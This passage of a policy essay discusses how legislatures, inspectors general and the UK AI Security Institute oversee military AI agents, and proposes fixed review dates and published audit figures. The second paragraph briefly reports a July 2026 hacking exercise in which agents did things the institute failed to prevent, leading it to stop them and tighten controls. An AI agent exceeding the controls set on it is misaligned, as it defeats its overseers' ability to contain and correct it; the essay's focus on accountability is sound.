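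Parliamentary committees have mostly produced recommendations. The Indian committee that wants officers to keep the final decision did not report a test of any system. In Britain, a House of Lords committee concluded in December 2023 that the government's practice on AI in weapons had fallen short of its stated ambitions, but the committee relied largely on public evidence. In the United States, the Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a law that would require appropriate human judgment in using autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Committees can summon ministers and change the law, but they rarely have staff who can examine an agent's logs.

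The most detailed findings about how AI agents behave have come from reports published after a delay. The UK AI Security Institute published its account of the July 2026 hacking exercise in October, after it had stopped the agents and tightened its controls. Outsiders could read what the agents did, what the institute had failed to prevent and how it responded. But the institute chose to publish, and an agency with a more embarrassing failure might not. Setting a fixed review date before anyone knows the results would make it harder to withhold them.

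None of these bodies appears to have published findings on how an AI agent behaved on a live classified network. A secret audit can still lead to repairs, but if only the audited agency reads the report, outsiders cannot tell whether it acted on the findings. An inspector general could publish two figures a year without describing any weakness: how many AI systems the agency runs on classified networks without a required safeguard, and how many serious audit findings are still open after 90 days.
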